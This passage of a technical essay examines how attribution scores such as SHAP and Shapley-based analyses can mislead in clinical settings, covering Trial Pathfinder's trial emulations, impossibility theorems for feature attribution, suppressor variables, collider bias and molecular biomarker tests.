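Confounding may be stronger in some groups than in others. Suppose a drug has a true hazard ratio of 0.80 in all patients, and one rule excludes people with weak kidneys. In ordinary care, doctors give the drug to such people only if they look robust, which the database doesn't record, so the emulated hazard ratio in this group is 0.60. Applying the rule removes these patients and raises the overall ratio towards 0.80. The rule therefore gets a positive score, the program drops it, and the hazard ratio falls. The excluded patients seem to benefit more than the rest only because doctors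 gave the drug to the strongest of them. Asthma got its negative score in the pneumonia model in a similar way, through decisions that affected the data but weren't explained in it.

Chance biases the result in the same direction. If the program chooses the rules and measures the result on the same records, it will tend to drop rules whose excluded patients happened to do well on the drug. A modest fall in the hazard ratio, such as the 0.05 in lung cancer, is therefore weaker evidence of extra benefit than it seems. Less evidence is needed to support the more cautious conclusion that many rules make little difference to the estimated effect.

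*Data-driven trial design* (Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the drug company Pfizer, applied a modified Trial Pathfinder to two trials of the antibody dupilumab, one in asthma and one in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). It compared how often the disease flared up with and without the drug, instead of comparing survival. In COPD, the relaxed rules increased the number of eligible patients from 4,333 to 118,739. The paper states that the estimates changed by less than 10%, but its table gives a rate ratio of 0.77 in the published COPD trial, 0.51 in the emulation with all the rules that could be checked, and 0.35 with the relaxed rules. A company that planned a new trial around 0.35 would probably recruit far too few patients to detect an effect of 0.77.

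To argue that confounding did not produce these results, Makgoeng and colleagues calculated E-values. An E-value is the strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole effect. For a rate ratio below 1, it is

$$E = r + \sqrt{r(r-1)}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\text{rate ratio}}$$

The formula gives an E-value of 5.16 for 0.35 and 3.33 for 0.51. The E-value rises as an estimate moves away from 1, even if confounding moved it. Much less confounding would be enough to explain only the shift between the two estimates, since the formula gives about 2.3 for $r = 0.51/0.35$.

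A larger dataset doesn't help with this problem. Orcutt and colleagues tested their own emulation method on partly simulated patients, for whom they knew the true effect. When the records contained every relevant factor, the estimates were typically within 4% of the truth. When a relevant factor was missing, the estimates became biased, and the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more often in larger samples, because the intervals were narrower but still centred on a biased estimate.

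### Prognosis and the patients outside the trials

Orcutt and colleagues wanted to know why cancer patients in ordinary care often do worse than trial participants on the same drug. Liu and colleagues had found that entry rules changed the hazard ratio very little, so the rules alone seemed unlikely to explain the difference. Another explanation might be that doctors mostly enrol patients with a good prognosis, whatever the rules allow.

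The team built a framework called TrialTranslator. For each of four common cancers, it trained a model to predict a patient's risk of death from facts such as age, weight loss, ECOG grade and blood values. It then emulated 11 landmark trials with the Flatiron data and split the patients in each into thirds of low, medium and high predicted risk. The emulations were better than those in myeloma but far from perfect. Nine of the 11 significantly favoured the new treatment, and five had hazard ratios within the original trial's confidence interval. On average, the estimated benefit was about a third smaller than in the trials.

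Patients at low and medium risk had survival times close to those in the trials. In the high-risk third, median survival on the new treatment was 62% shorter than in the trials on average. The survival gain from treatment was also smaller. In KEYNOTE-189, a lung cancer trial, median survival was 22.0 months with the new treatment and 10.6 without it. In the emulation, the figures were 23.9 and 19.8 months for low-risk patients but only 5.1 and 4.7 months for high-risk patients. The pattern did not hold in CHAARTED, a prostate cancer trial, where high-risk patients gained almost a year in the emulation and low-risk patients gained nothing.

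As in the earlier study, the entry rules made little difference. The main analysis had required only the right cancer, line of treatment and tumour markers. When the researchers also applied the trials' strict rules, the gain in median survival changed by less than three months in 31 of 33 comparisons. But three months is a wide margin, because seven of the 11 high-risk groups gained no more than that.

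These results suggest that patients outside the trials may benefit less than those inside. A hazard ratio can stay the same while the benefit in months shrinks. If the death rate is constant over time, a hazard ratio of 0.80 lengthens median survival by a quarter, so a patient who would otherwise live 16 months gains four months, while one who would otherwise live four months gains one. In KEYNOTE-189, even the relative gain was smaller in the high-risk group, about 9% compared with 21% in the low-risk group. A trial that drops a rule with a score near zero may therefore admit patients for whom the drug does little, even if the hazard ratio stays the same. Orcutt and colleagues recommend that trials assess each patient's prognosis at entry and include more high-risk patients, whose response may differ.

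### Use in the design of real trials

Zou told The Stanford Daily in 2021 that Genentech and its parent company Roche were already building a product based on Trial Pathfinder. A talk by the study's first author, Liu, in *AI for Clinical Trials and Precision Medicine*, includes a part called "Piloted by Roche to Guide Cancer Trial Design". In *A conversation with James Zou, PhD, Assistant Professor of Biomedical Data Science* (Siranosian, 2022), Zou said only that the findings "may help relax" restrictive rules. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, still lists Trial Pathfinder among studies carried out on a computer. None of these accounts names a trial that used the program to set its entry rules.

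Trial designers can also loosen entry rules without such a program and rely on randomisation to control confounding. Pragmatica-Lung, a large American trial with unusually broad entry rules, tested a drug combination for lung cancer. News Medical's *SWOG S2302 Pragmatica-Lung study demonstrates value of streamlined clinical trials* (2025) reports that the trial quickly enrolled patients who broadly resembled the American population. The combination did not significantly extend survival compared with standard treatment.

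## A proof that attribution scores can fail to reveal how a model responds to change

In Trial Pathfinder, an entry rule with a score of zero could still change the hazard ratio if a designer removed it, because its effect depended on which other rules applied. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that scores can fail in a similar way even when a model's inputs do not interact. Without further knowledge of the model, someone who uses SHAP scores to predict how changing an input would affect the model's output may do no better than random guessing.

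### Two patients with the same score who need opposite changes

Potassium helps control the heartbeat, and too little or too much of it in the blood can be dangerous. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a serious heart-rhythm disturbance from potassium alone. The predicted risk is 30% at 3.0 mmol/l, falls in a straight line to 5% at 4.5, and rises in a straight line to 30% at 6.0. The average prediction for the baseline patients is 10%. Because potassium is the only input, its attribution score is the patient's prediction minus this average.

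| Potassium (mmol/l) | Predicted risk | Score | Change that lowers the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 30% | +20 | More potassium |
| 4.2 | 10% | 0 | More potassium |
| 4.5 | 5% | −5 | None |
| 4.8 | 10% | 0 | Less potassium |
| 6.0 | 30% | +20 | Less potassium |

The patients at 3.0 and 6.0 have the same score but need opposite changes in potassium. At 4.2 the score is zero, but the prediction falls to 5% if potassium rises by 0.3 and climbs to 15% if potassium falls by 0.3. A reader could easily misread the zero as meaning that potassium makes no difference.

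A doctor would probably not be misled here, because the potassium value appears beside the score and doctors know that very high and very low levels are both dangerous. But that knowledge comes from medical training, not from the score. The doctor could not rely on it when faced with an unfamiliar biomarker, or with a model that had learned something unexpected, as the pneumonia model did about asthma.

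### The two properties behind the result

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the first of Lundberg and Lee's three properties, that the scores sum to the patient's prediction minus the average baseline prediction:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ stands for the patient's values, and $X$ is a patient drawn at random from the baseline.

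An additive model is a sum of separate curves, $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$, one for each input. A method is linear if, in such a model, it gives each input the score that input would get if its own curve were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the patient.

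In an additive model, the two properties together leave a method no freedom. By linearity, the score of input $j$ depends only on its own curve, and by completeness it must then equal

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This is the height of the curve at the patient's value, compared with its average height. Anyone considering a change needs to know how steeply the curve rises or falls at that point, and the formula does not include the slope. Completeness makes SHAP attractive for dividing up a prediction, but it is also partly why the scores cannot be used to answer the model question.

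### The reader as a diagnostic test

Bilodeau and colleagues make the comparison with a coin precise by treating the reader of the scores as someone testing a hypothesis. The reader starts with a null hypothesis about how the model behaves near one patient, looks at the scores and decides whether to reject it. In the "recourse" task, the reader wants to know whether the prediction rises or falls as an input increases, perhaps because the patient hopes to lower it. In the "spurious features" task, the reader asks whether the model responds to an input at all, for example whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

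As with a diagnostic test, two numbers describe how well the reader does. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. A perfect reader has 1 for both. A reader who ignores the scores and rejects at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and any other biased coin also gives a total of 1. According to the theorem, every complete and linear method and every rule for reading its scores satisfy

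$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Both numbers refer to the worst case, meaning the model on which the reader does worst.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the models that might have produced the scores must include piecewise linear ones, whose graphs are made of straight segments, like the potassium model's. Common neural networks can represent such functions. Second, the baseline must include some patients outside the range of values the reader is asking about.

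### How the proof works

The second assumption matters because the proof changes the model at inputs far from the patient's. Suppose the baseline consists of ten people, eight with a potassium of 4.5, one with 3.0 and one with 6.0. Their average prediction is (8 × 5 + 30 + 30)/10 = 10%, as before. The first row below is the earlier potassium model, and the other two are new models with straight lines between the points shown.

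| Model | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling near 4.2 | 30% | 11.7% | 10% | 8.3% | 5% | 30% |
| Flat near 4.2 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Rising near 4.2 | 30% | 8.3% | 10% | 11.7% | 5% | 30% |

All three models predict 10% for a patient with a potassium of 4.2, and all three have an average prediction of 10%, so potassium's score is zero in each. A reader who sees the score, the prediction and the baseline average still cannot tell which way the prediction would move if potassium changed.

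Conversely, a patient's score can change even if the model's predictions near that patient's potassium stay the same. If the first model predicted 80% instead of 30% at 6.0, and nothing changed near 4.2, the average prediction would rise to 15% and the patient at 4.2 would score −5.

To prove the theorem, let the null hypothesis be that the prediction falls as potassium rises, and the alternative that it rises. Let $h(0)$ be the probability that the reader rejects the null hypothesis after seeing a score of zero. The reader is then right about the falling model with probability $1 - h(0)$ and right about the rising model with probability $h(0)$. Worst-case specificity is therefore at most $1 - h(0)$ and worst-case sensitivity at most $h(0)$, so their sum is at most 1. Having more inputs does not help the reader, because linearity allows the potassium curve to be redrawn without affecting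 any other input's score.

### Tests on trained networks

The proof shows only that misleading models exist. The third potassium model's output rises to 11.7% and then drops to 5% within 0.2 mmol/l, and training on real patients might never produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They computed SHAP and integrated-gradients scores, used them to answer the recourse and spurious-feature questions, and compared the answers with the networks' actual behaviour. One dataset contained measurements of wine, and another, CIFAR-10, contained small photographs of animals and vehicles.

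The sensitivity and specificity pairs lay close to the line for random guessing. Accuracy alone could have hidden this. If a network ignores an input in 80% of cases, a reader who always answers "ignored" is right 80% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero. The attribution scores gave no better accuracy than guessing on the same unbalanced data.

Some simpler methods did better. The plain gradient, the slope of the prediction at the patient's exact value, is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. At 4.2 mmol/l it is about −17 points per mmol/l, which correctly shows that a small increase in potassium would lower the prediction. The gradient is less reliable for larger changes. A clinician following it would keep raising the potassium of a patient at 4.4, but the prediction starts to climb again after 4.5.

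These experiments give good reason to think the theorem applies to more than contrived models. However, hospital records are very different from the wine data and photographs used here, so the failure rate for clinical models may differ.

### Running the model on changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. For the patient at 4.2, running the model at 3.9, 4.2 and 4.5 gives 15%, 10% and 5%, so the output falls as the input rises over that range.

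They also calculate how many runs a reader needs to find out whether a model responds to an input. The reader runs the model at $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the patient's own value, and concludes that the input matters if the prediction ever changes. If the model really is flat, the reader will never be wrong, so specificity is 1. For sensitivity, Bilodeau and colleagues give

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

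where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the variation the reader wants to detect and $L$ is the most that the prediction can change per unit of the input. In the potassium model $L$ is 16.7 points. For a range of 0.3 mmol/l either side and a variation of 1 point, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%.

The number of runs rises steeply with the number of inputs varied at once. In an example in the paper's appendix, varying one input takes about five runs and varying ten together takes about 22,000, because a 40% chance for each input multiplies to about 1 in 9,500 for all ten. Even this is less of a burden than it sounds, since the Bilodeau team's own SHAP calculations used 50,000 samples (100 × 500). A doctor considering one or two treatable values needs only a handful of runs.

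Direct runs also rest on the assumption that $L$ has some limit, because a prediction that could change arbitrarily fast might jump between two tested values without the reader noticing. The answer also applies only to the model, so the fall from 10% to 5% does not mean that a potassium tablet would halve the patient's risk.

### Models that escape the theorem

In a linear model, a reader can recover the slope by dividing the attribution score by the patient's distance from the average. Suppose each extra mmol/l of potassium adds 4 points to the prediction. Potassium then scores +4 for a patient 1 mmol/l above the average and −4 for a patient 1 mmol/l below it, and the division gives a slope of 4 for both. The sign alone would still mislead, because more potassium raises the second patient's prediction even though the score is negative.

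In other additive models, such as the three potassium models, one patient's score can fail to reveal how the model responds to change. But if a researcher plots the scores of many patients against their potassium values, the points trace the model's curve and show its slope. This is why the curves of the readable pneumonia model were so useful. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about the display a doctor sees at the bedside, which usually contains a single patient's scores. When inputs interact, plotting many patients is also unreliable, as the example of age in the heart disease model showed.

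Many clinical models consist of decision trees, whose predictions change in steps and so do not obviously meet the first assumption. Günther, Szabados and colleagues obtained a related result that covers them in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). They start with all the models that make the same prediction for one patient, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit arbitrary patterns. SHAP scores are not informative about decision trees in general, but they become informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactual explanations, which state what input changes would have changed the prediction, become informative if there is a limit on how fast the prediction can change.

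Günther and colleagues conclude that developers should disclose such facts about their models or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around the patient. Otherwise, they argue, current explanations of single predictions are "meaningless". This is about right for the model question, since a score of zero is consistent with all three potassium models. But it is too strong as a general verdict, because the same score rules out every model in which this patient's prediction differs from the average. A doctor who only wants to know whether potassium sets this patient apart from the others may find that useful.

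### Does the theorem apply to Trial Pathfinder?

Bilodeau and colleagues mention Trial Pathfinder as a use of attribution scores that their result calls into question, but their proof does not strictly apply to it. The proof relies on changing a curve at values far from the patient's while keeping it fixed near the patient, and an entry rule has no distant values because it is either on or off. If the rules did not interact, each score would be exactly the change in the hazard ratio from applying that rule.

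Rules can interact, however, which leads to the same conclusion in another way. The first emulation below is the earlier example with rules A and B. The other two are alternatives with the same scores.

| | First emulation | Second emulation | Third emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B only | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
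| Score of A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of B | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Effect of dropping A | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

Adding the same amount to "A only" and "B only" leaves both scores unchanged but changes the effect of dropping A by that amount. The same scores are therefore compatible with a harmful, neutral or beneficial effect, and the argument about sensitivity and specificity still holds. Bilodeau and colleagues are right about Trial Pathfinder, but their proof does not show why.

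How much this matters in a real trial depends on how strongly its rules interact. If they interact weakly, the scores will be close to the true effects. The direct check is to emulate the trial without the rule in question, which is equivalent to running a prediction model on a changed input.

SHAP scores can also fail to show how a prediction model responds to changes in on/off inputs. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a model with two such inputs. In the case they consider, both inputs are on and the output is 1. Switching off the first input changes the output to 1.5, while switching off the second leaves it at 1. Yet SHAP gives the first input a score of zero and the second a score of 0.25.

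The zero again results from cancellation. The baseline treats all four combinations of the inputs as equally likely, which gives an average output of 0.75. Fixing the first input at "on" raises this average to 1, an effect of +0.25. If the second input is already fixed at "on", the average starts at 1.25, and fixing the first lowers it to 1, an effect of −0.25. Létoffé and colleagues also construct models with the same defect that have continuous inputs and no sudden jumps in the output.

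Their remedy keeps the Shapley formula but gives a group of inputs the value 1 if fixing those inputs guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the first input then scores 1 and the second 0, as they should. The researchers compared the new rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small set of flower measurements. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which fits most of the larger datasets but overstates the disagreement on the small ones.

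The corrected scores would not help with potassium. They can never be negative, and the patients at 3.0 and 6.0 would both score 1. The scores address the spurious-feature question, but they do not show a doctor whether to raise or lower a value.

### Why a method built for recourse has limits too

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution method can have two desirable properties at once. The first is that the scores point in a direction that brings the user a sufficient improvement whenever one is within reach. The second is that a tiny change in the user's input values does not make the scores jump. For these models, a method with the first property must therefore sometimes give very different scores to nearly identical people.

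One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. A user can fix a rejected picture by darkening a person who is slightly darker than the background, or lightening one who is slightly lighter. Over a series of pictures in which the person gradually changes from much darker than the background to much lighter, the score for the person's brightness starts out negative, meaning "make it darker", and ends up positive. If the score never jumps, it must pass through zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives no direction, although the user could easily fix the picture either way.

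The V-shaped potassium model does not create this conflict. A score that indicates "raise" at 3.0 and "lower" at 6.0 can pass through zero at 4.5, where the patient would not benefit from a change. The conflict arises when patients in the middle would benefit, as in a model that predicts the highest risk for moderately abnormal values because doctors treat extreme ones more aggressively.

This result covers all attribution methods, including those that turn counterfactual explanations into scores, whereas the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete and linear ones. Fokkema and colleagues note that the later theorem could reach broader conclusions because it covers a narrower class of methods. They also suggest getting round their own result by offering the user several options instead of one set of scores. In the photograph example, the website could tell the user that either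 change will work.

### Correlated inputs

Researchers also use scores to decide which inputs to remove from a model. They average the size of each input's scores over all patients and discard the inputs with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found that an input can score exactly zero for every patient and still affect the predictions.

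In their counterexample, the data points lie on a ring, so the value of one input restricts the possible values of the other. The marginal version of SHAP also runs the model on input combinations off the ring, where there are no data. The researchers chose the model's outputs there to cancel the effect of the first input everywhere on the ring.

Their solution is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores. The rows then describe artificial patients who combine, say, one person's age with another's blood pressure. If an input's average score is close to zero for these patients, removing that input will have little effect on the predictions. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP scores. It is compatible with the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues because it uses scores from the whole range of possible inputs and supports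 only the conclusion that the input can be removed with little effect.

Correlation between features causes a different problem when a hospital retrains its model. Blood urea and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail, so two versions of the model may predict equally well even if one relies mainly on urea and the other mainly on creatinine. If a ranking of features by importance stays the same for both versions, it must be wrong about one of them, unless it ranks urea and creatinine equally.

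In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties. They verified the proof with the proof checker Lean. They call the last property completeness, which here does not mean that scores add up to a prediction. They also mistakenly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

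Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They recommend retraining the model at least 25 times and averaging the scores, which brings the rate of reversals below 1% and gives equivalent inputs roughly equal scores. Averaging is sensible for a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease. A hospital that uses only one of the retrained models still has to find out whether that model relies on urea or creatinine, particularly if one of the two tests is often missing.

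## Molecular tests for cancer: when a high score marks a helper variable

Strongly correlated inputs, such as urea and creatinine, are common in molecular medicine. One blood or tissue sample can yield measurements of thousands of genes or proteins, many of which rise and fall together. Researchers have used Shapley values to explain tests built from such measurements and to search for new biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or its likely course. A model trained on these data can rely heavily on a measurement unrelated to the disease because it can use that measurement to remove noise from another.

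### A blood test with eight inputs

VeriStrat is a blood test for patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. A laboratory measures eight protein peaks in the blood, and a program compares them with the peaks of 26 reference patients. All 26 had taken gefitinib, a drug that blocks a growth signal in tumour cells. Half had remained stable for a long time and are labelled "Good", and the other half had quickly got worse and are labelled "Poor". The program finds the seven reference patients most similar to the new patient and returns the label that most of them have.

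In *Explaining multivariate molecular diagnostic tests via Shapley values*, Roder, Maguire and colleagues (2021) calculated how much each peak contributed to the test results of 256 patients from a lung cancer trial. The researchers all worked for Biodesix, which makes the test. They counted a Good result as +1, a Poor result as −1 and a test with no peaks as 0, and reran the program with every possible group of peaks. Eight peaks form only 256 groups, so they could calculate the Shapley values exactly. As in Trial Pathfinder, they needed no substitute values for absent inputs, because the program can search for similar patients using whichever peaks remain.

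For 39% of the Good results and 19% of the Poor ones, all eight peaks had scores of the same size, 1/8. Any single peak would have given these patients the same result, and removing one from the full test would change nothing, although the equal scores make it look as if the test needed every peak. In a Good result of this kind, the first peak added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other seven add nothing. Each peak comes first in one-eighth of the possible orders, so each scores 1/8.

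In most of the other patients, two peaks stood out. Both come at least partly from serum amyloid A, a protein that rises during inflammation. The attribution scores were usually similar when the laboratory measured a sample twice, but they varied more in patients close to the border between Good and Poor. A laboratory can soundly use these scores to learn which peaks affect the results most and which patients have unstable explanations.

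KernelSHAP gave almost all the credit to the same two peaks and missed the patients with equal scores. Like other marginal methods, it ran the test on combinations of peak values that do not occur in real blood. Roder and colleagues treat the difference as an approximation error, which is only partly fair. Their own attribution values measure what happens when the program uses fewer peaks, whereas SHAP measures how the full eight-peak test responds to substituted peak values.

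Doctors seem to have acted on the test's results. Efimova, Berse and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions surrounding genomic and proteomic testing among United States veterans*, followed 69 veterans who took the test between 2013 and 2015. Of the 50 with a Good result, 37 received erlotinib, a drug similar to gefitinib, compared with two of the 19 with a Poor result. One doctor who had already prescribed erlotinib stopped it after a Poor result. But these doctors saw only the Good or Poor label, because Roder and colleagues calculated the attribution scores years later. Roder and colleagues report no treatment decision based on the scores, and they warn that Shapley values do not directly reveal the biology behind a test.

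### A marker that corrects another marker

The VeriStrat peaks carry information about how long patients are likely to live, but a marker can also score highly without carrying any information about the disease. Suppose that a blood marker M is the sum of a disease signal and an inflammation signal. The disease signal is 10 in people with cancer and 0 in everyone else. The inflammation signal is 10 in half of the people and 0 in the rest, regardless of whether they have cancer. A second marker measures inflammation alone.

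A model that subtracts the second marker from M recovers the disease signal perfectly. The table shows its SHAP scores relative to a baseline population with equal numbers of the four kinds of people, where the average output is 5.

| Person | M | Inflammation | Output | Score of M | Score of inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer, no inflammation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +5 |
| No cancer, inflammation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
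| Cancer, no inflammation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | +5 |
| Cancer, inflammation | 20 | 10 | 10 | +10 | −5 |

M alone can't distinguish the two people in the middle rows, and inflammation alone is no better than chance. Statisticians call a helper like the inflammation marker a suppressor variable, because it suppresses the noise in another variable. High inflammation always gets a negative score here, so a doctor could conclude that it protects against cancer. In the third row, the scores even attribute the detection of the cancer entirely to the inflammation marker. The scores are faithful to the model, but in this example inflammation neither causes nor prevents cancer.

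Changing an input to the model also has a different effect from changing the patient's condition. For the person in the last row, changing only the inflammation reading from 10 to 0 would raise the output from 10 to 20. If a drug removed the inflammation itself, the person would still have cancer, and the output would stay at 10 because M would also fall by 10.

Ranking the markers by the average size of their scores does not identify the helper, because M and inflammation both average 5. If the model split M's weight equally between two copies of M, each copy would average 2.5 and inflammation would rank first.

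Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general case for two markers with random noise, only the first of which contains the disease signal. For the best possible classifier, the marginal SHAP score of the second marker is

$$\phi_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}\, x_2$$

Here $x_2$ is the second marker's value, $\alpha$ is the weight of the first marker, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two markers, and $c$ is the correlation between the two noises. The helper's score increases as the markers share more noise, even though the helper is unrelated to the disease.

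Integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. Fitting a separate model for each group of inputs, which is close to what Roder and colleagues did, does not remove it. Wilming and colleagues found that methods that account for how the inputs vary together can give the helper a score of zero. One such method measures how strongly each input varies with the model's output. In the table, inflammation is equally common at outputs of 0 and 10, so this method would correctly give it zero.

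Nobody knows how often helper variables distort explanations of real medical models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem in simulations with SHAP and several other methods, and notes that its extent probably differs between fields. The paper recommends that researchers test their explanation method on simulated data that resemble their own.

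### Why the helper looks protective

Across the whole population in the table, inflammation is unrelated to cancer. But among people whose M is 10, everyone without inflammation has cancer and nobody with inflammation does. The link appears because M is a common effect of cancer and inflammation, so if inflammation does not account for a raised M, cancer must.

Statisticians call this collider bias. It also explains why age seemed to protect against kidney disease in Carriero and colleagues' simulated hospital patients. That bias came from including only hospital patients, so data on the general population would have removed it. A more representative sample would not help here, because the bias arises from the model's use of M as an input.

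In an example from *cc-Shapley*, a patient may eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus random variation. A reading of 125 could come from a patient with diabetes who skipped breakfast, or from one without diabetes who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative score for diabetes. Nobody would conclude that a large breakfast prevents diabetes, but few readers could spot the same mistake with an unfamiliar protein.

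Collider bias can also reverse the score of a genuine risk factor. In a second simulation in the same paper, high body mass index was associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but it received negative scores when the model also used two measures of blood sugar. The researchers saw a similar pattern in real measurements of proteins in cells. Higher levels of the protein PKC were associated with slightly higher levels of the protein they were predicting, but PKC's scores were mixed or negative when the model included the other proteins. They propose a corrected score, which requires a diagram of what causes what.

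A simpler check is whether a high-scoring marker is associated with the disease on its own. If it isn't, it may be a helper, but some markers matter only in combination. For example, if a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active in half of the population independently of the other, neither gene alone is associated with the disease.

### Ranking 19,000 genes

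This check is important when researchers use attribution scores to look for new biomarkers. For *Discovery of primary prostate cancer biomarkers using cross cancer learning* (2021), Zhou, Arslanturk and colleagues had relatively few samples of healthy prostate tissue, so they added data on breast and ovarian cancer, which share some defects in DNA repair with prostate cancer. The combined data covered the activity of 19,181 genes in 2,180 samples of tumours and neighbouring healthy tissue.

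They trained a neural network to compress each sample into 12 numbers and predict from them which organ the sample came from and whether it was a tumour. The network's accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 94% on test samples, compared with 54% when they trained it on prostate samples alone. They then approximated SHAP scores from the network's gradients and ranked the genes by their total contribution. *ADIRF*, *SLC2A5*, *C3orf86* and *HSPA1B* were among the highest-ranked for prostate cancer.

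To test the ranking, the researchers trained new networks to distinguish prostate tumours from healthy prostate tissue using small sets of genes. The area under the curve was 0.95 with highly ranked genes and 0.93 with random genes chosen from those whose activity differs between tumours and healthy tissue. The highly ranked genes were therefore informative, but little more so than genes chosen by a simple comparison of activity. In a separate dataset, the area under the curve was 0.84 with 17 of the top 40 genes and 0.62 with genes picked at random from the whole dataset. This gap is larger, but the test used only 20 samples and a weaker baseline. Zhou and colleagues also report a p-value below 0.00001 from a comparison with 400 random sets of genes, although 400 sets can't support a value much below 1/400, or 0.0025.

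Most of the top-ranked genes are probably not purely helper variables. Nine of the top ten in the combined ranking for the three cancers also differed in activity in a separate statistical analysis, and the tenth narrowly missed the cut-off. But a gene could score highly because it helps the network recognise the organ. The data included 371 ovarian tumours and no healthy ovarian tissue, so the network could not distinguish signs of ovarian cancer from signs of the ovary itself. This weakens the paper's claim that genes such as *EEPD1* are important in all three cancers.

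The ranking did not lead to any clinical decision, and the researchers left the search for suitable drugs to future work. Their results also show that such a ranking is a poor guide to treatment, because a gene can matter for treatment through a mutation that does not show up in its activity. Genes already known from the literature, including *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, predicted tumours less well than the top-ranked genes, mainly because the activity of several of them did not differ between the groups compared. Yet doctors use mutations in the two *BRCA* genes to select patients for drugs called PARP inhibitors.

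A ranking can still help a laboratory decide which of thousands of genes to study first. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Drives Advances in Multi-Omics Analysis and Precision Medicine for Sepsis*, recommend using SHAP on molecular data in this way, followed by experiments or formal causal analyses. For example, researchers might switch a gene off in tumour cells to see whether the cells grow more slowly. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review, lists several studies that selected genes or microbes with SHAP and notes that all of them needed further investigation to confirm their findings.

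### From marker to treatment target

A marker can guide treatment without being a drug target. Fidler, Fhied and colleagues (2018), in *The serum-based VeriStrat® test is associated with proinflammatory reactants and clinical outcome*, studied 127 patients whose lung cancer had worsened after their first chemotherapy. Patients with a Poor result had a median survival of 8.6 weeks on erlotinib and 16.3 weeks on further chemotherapy. Those with a Good result had a median survival of 41.6 weeks on erlotinib and 35.7 weeks on chemotherapy. If these differences are real, doctors should avoid erlotinib after a Poor result, whatever the biological reason. Because doctors chose the treatments in this study, the randomised trial that supplied samples for Roder and colleagues is more convincing evidence, and it found a similar pattern.

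Poor results were associated with high levels of several inflammatory proteins, including C-reactive protein (CRP) and interleukin-6. To show that reducing inflammation would help these patients, researchers would need evidence that changing the inflammation changes the course of the disease.

Inherited variation is one source of such evidence. Some people inherit gene variants that raise their CRP throughout life, and because inheritance is close to random, they should otherwise resemble everyone else. CRP predicts heart disease, but *Targeting inflammation to reduce cardiovascular disease risk* cites an analysis of nearly 200,000 people in which genetically higher CRP did not raise the risk (relative risk 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). CRP therefore seems to be a sign of the process that damages the heart rather than a cause of the damage. According to *Incorporating biological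 and clinical insights into variant choice for Mendelian randomisation*, the genetic evidence instead implicates the interleukin-6 receptor, which acts earlier in the same process.

Even a drug target with genetic support can fail in a trial. Novo Nordisk (2026) announced a randomised trial of ziltivekimab, a drug that blocks interleukin-6, in people with heart disease, kidney disease and inflammation. The drug lowered interleukin-6 and CRP, but major cardiovascular events were as common as with placebo (hazard ratio 0.99).

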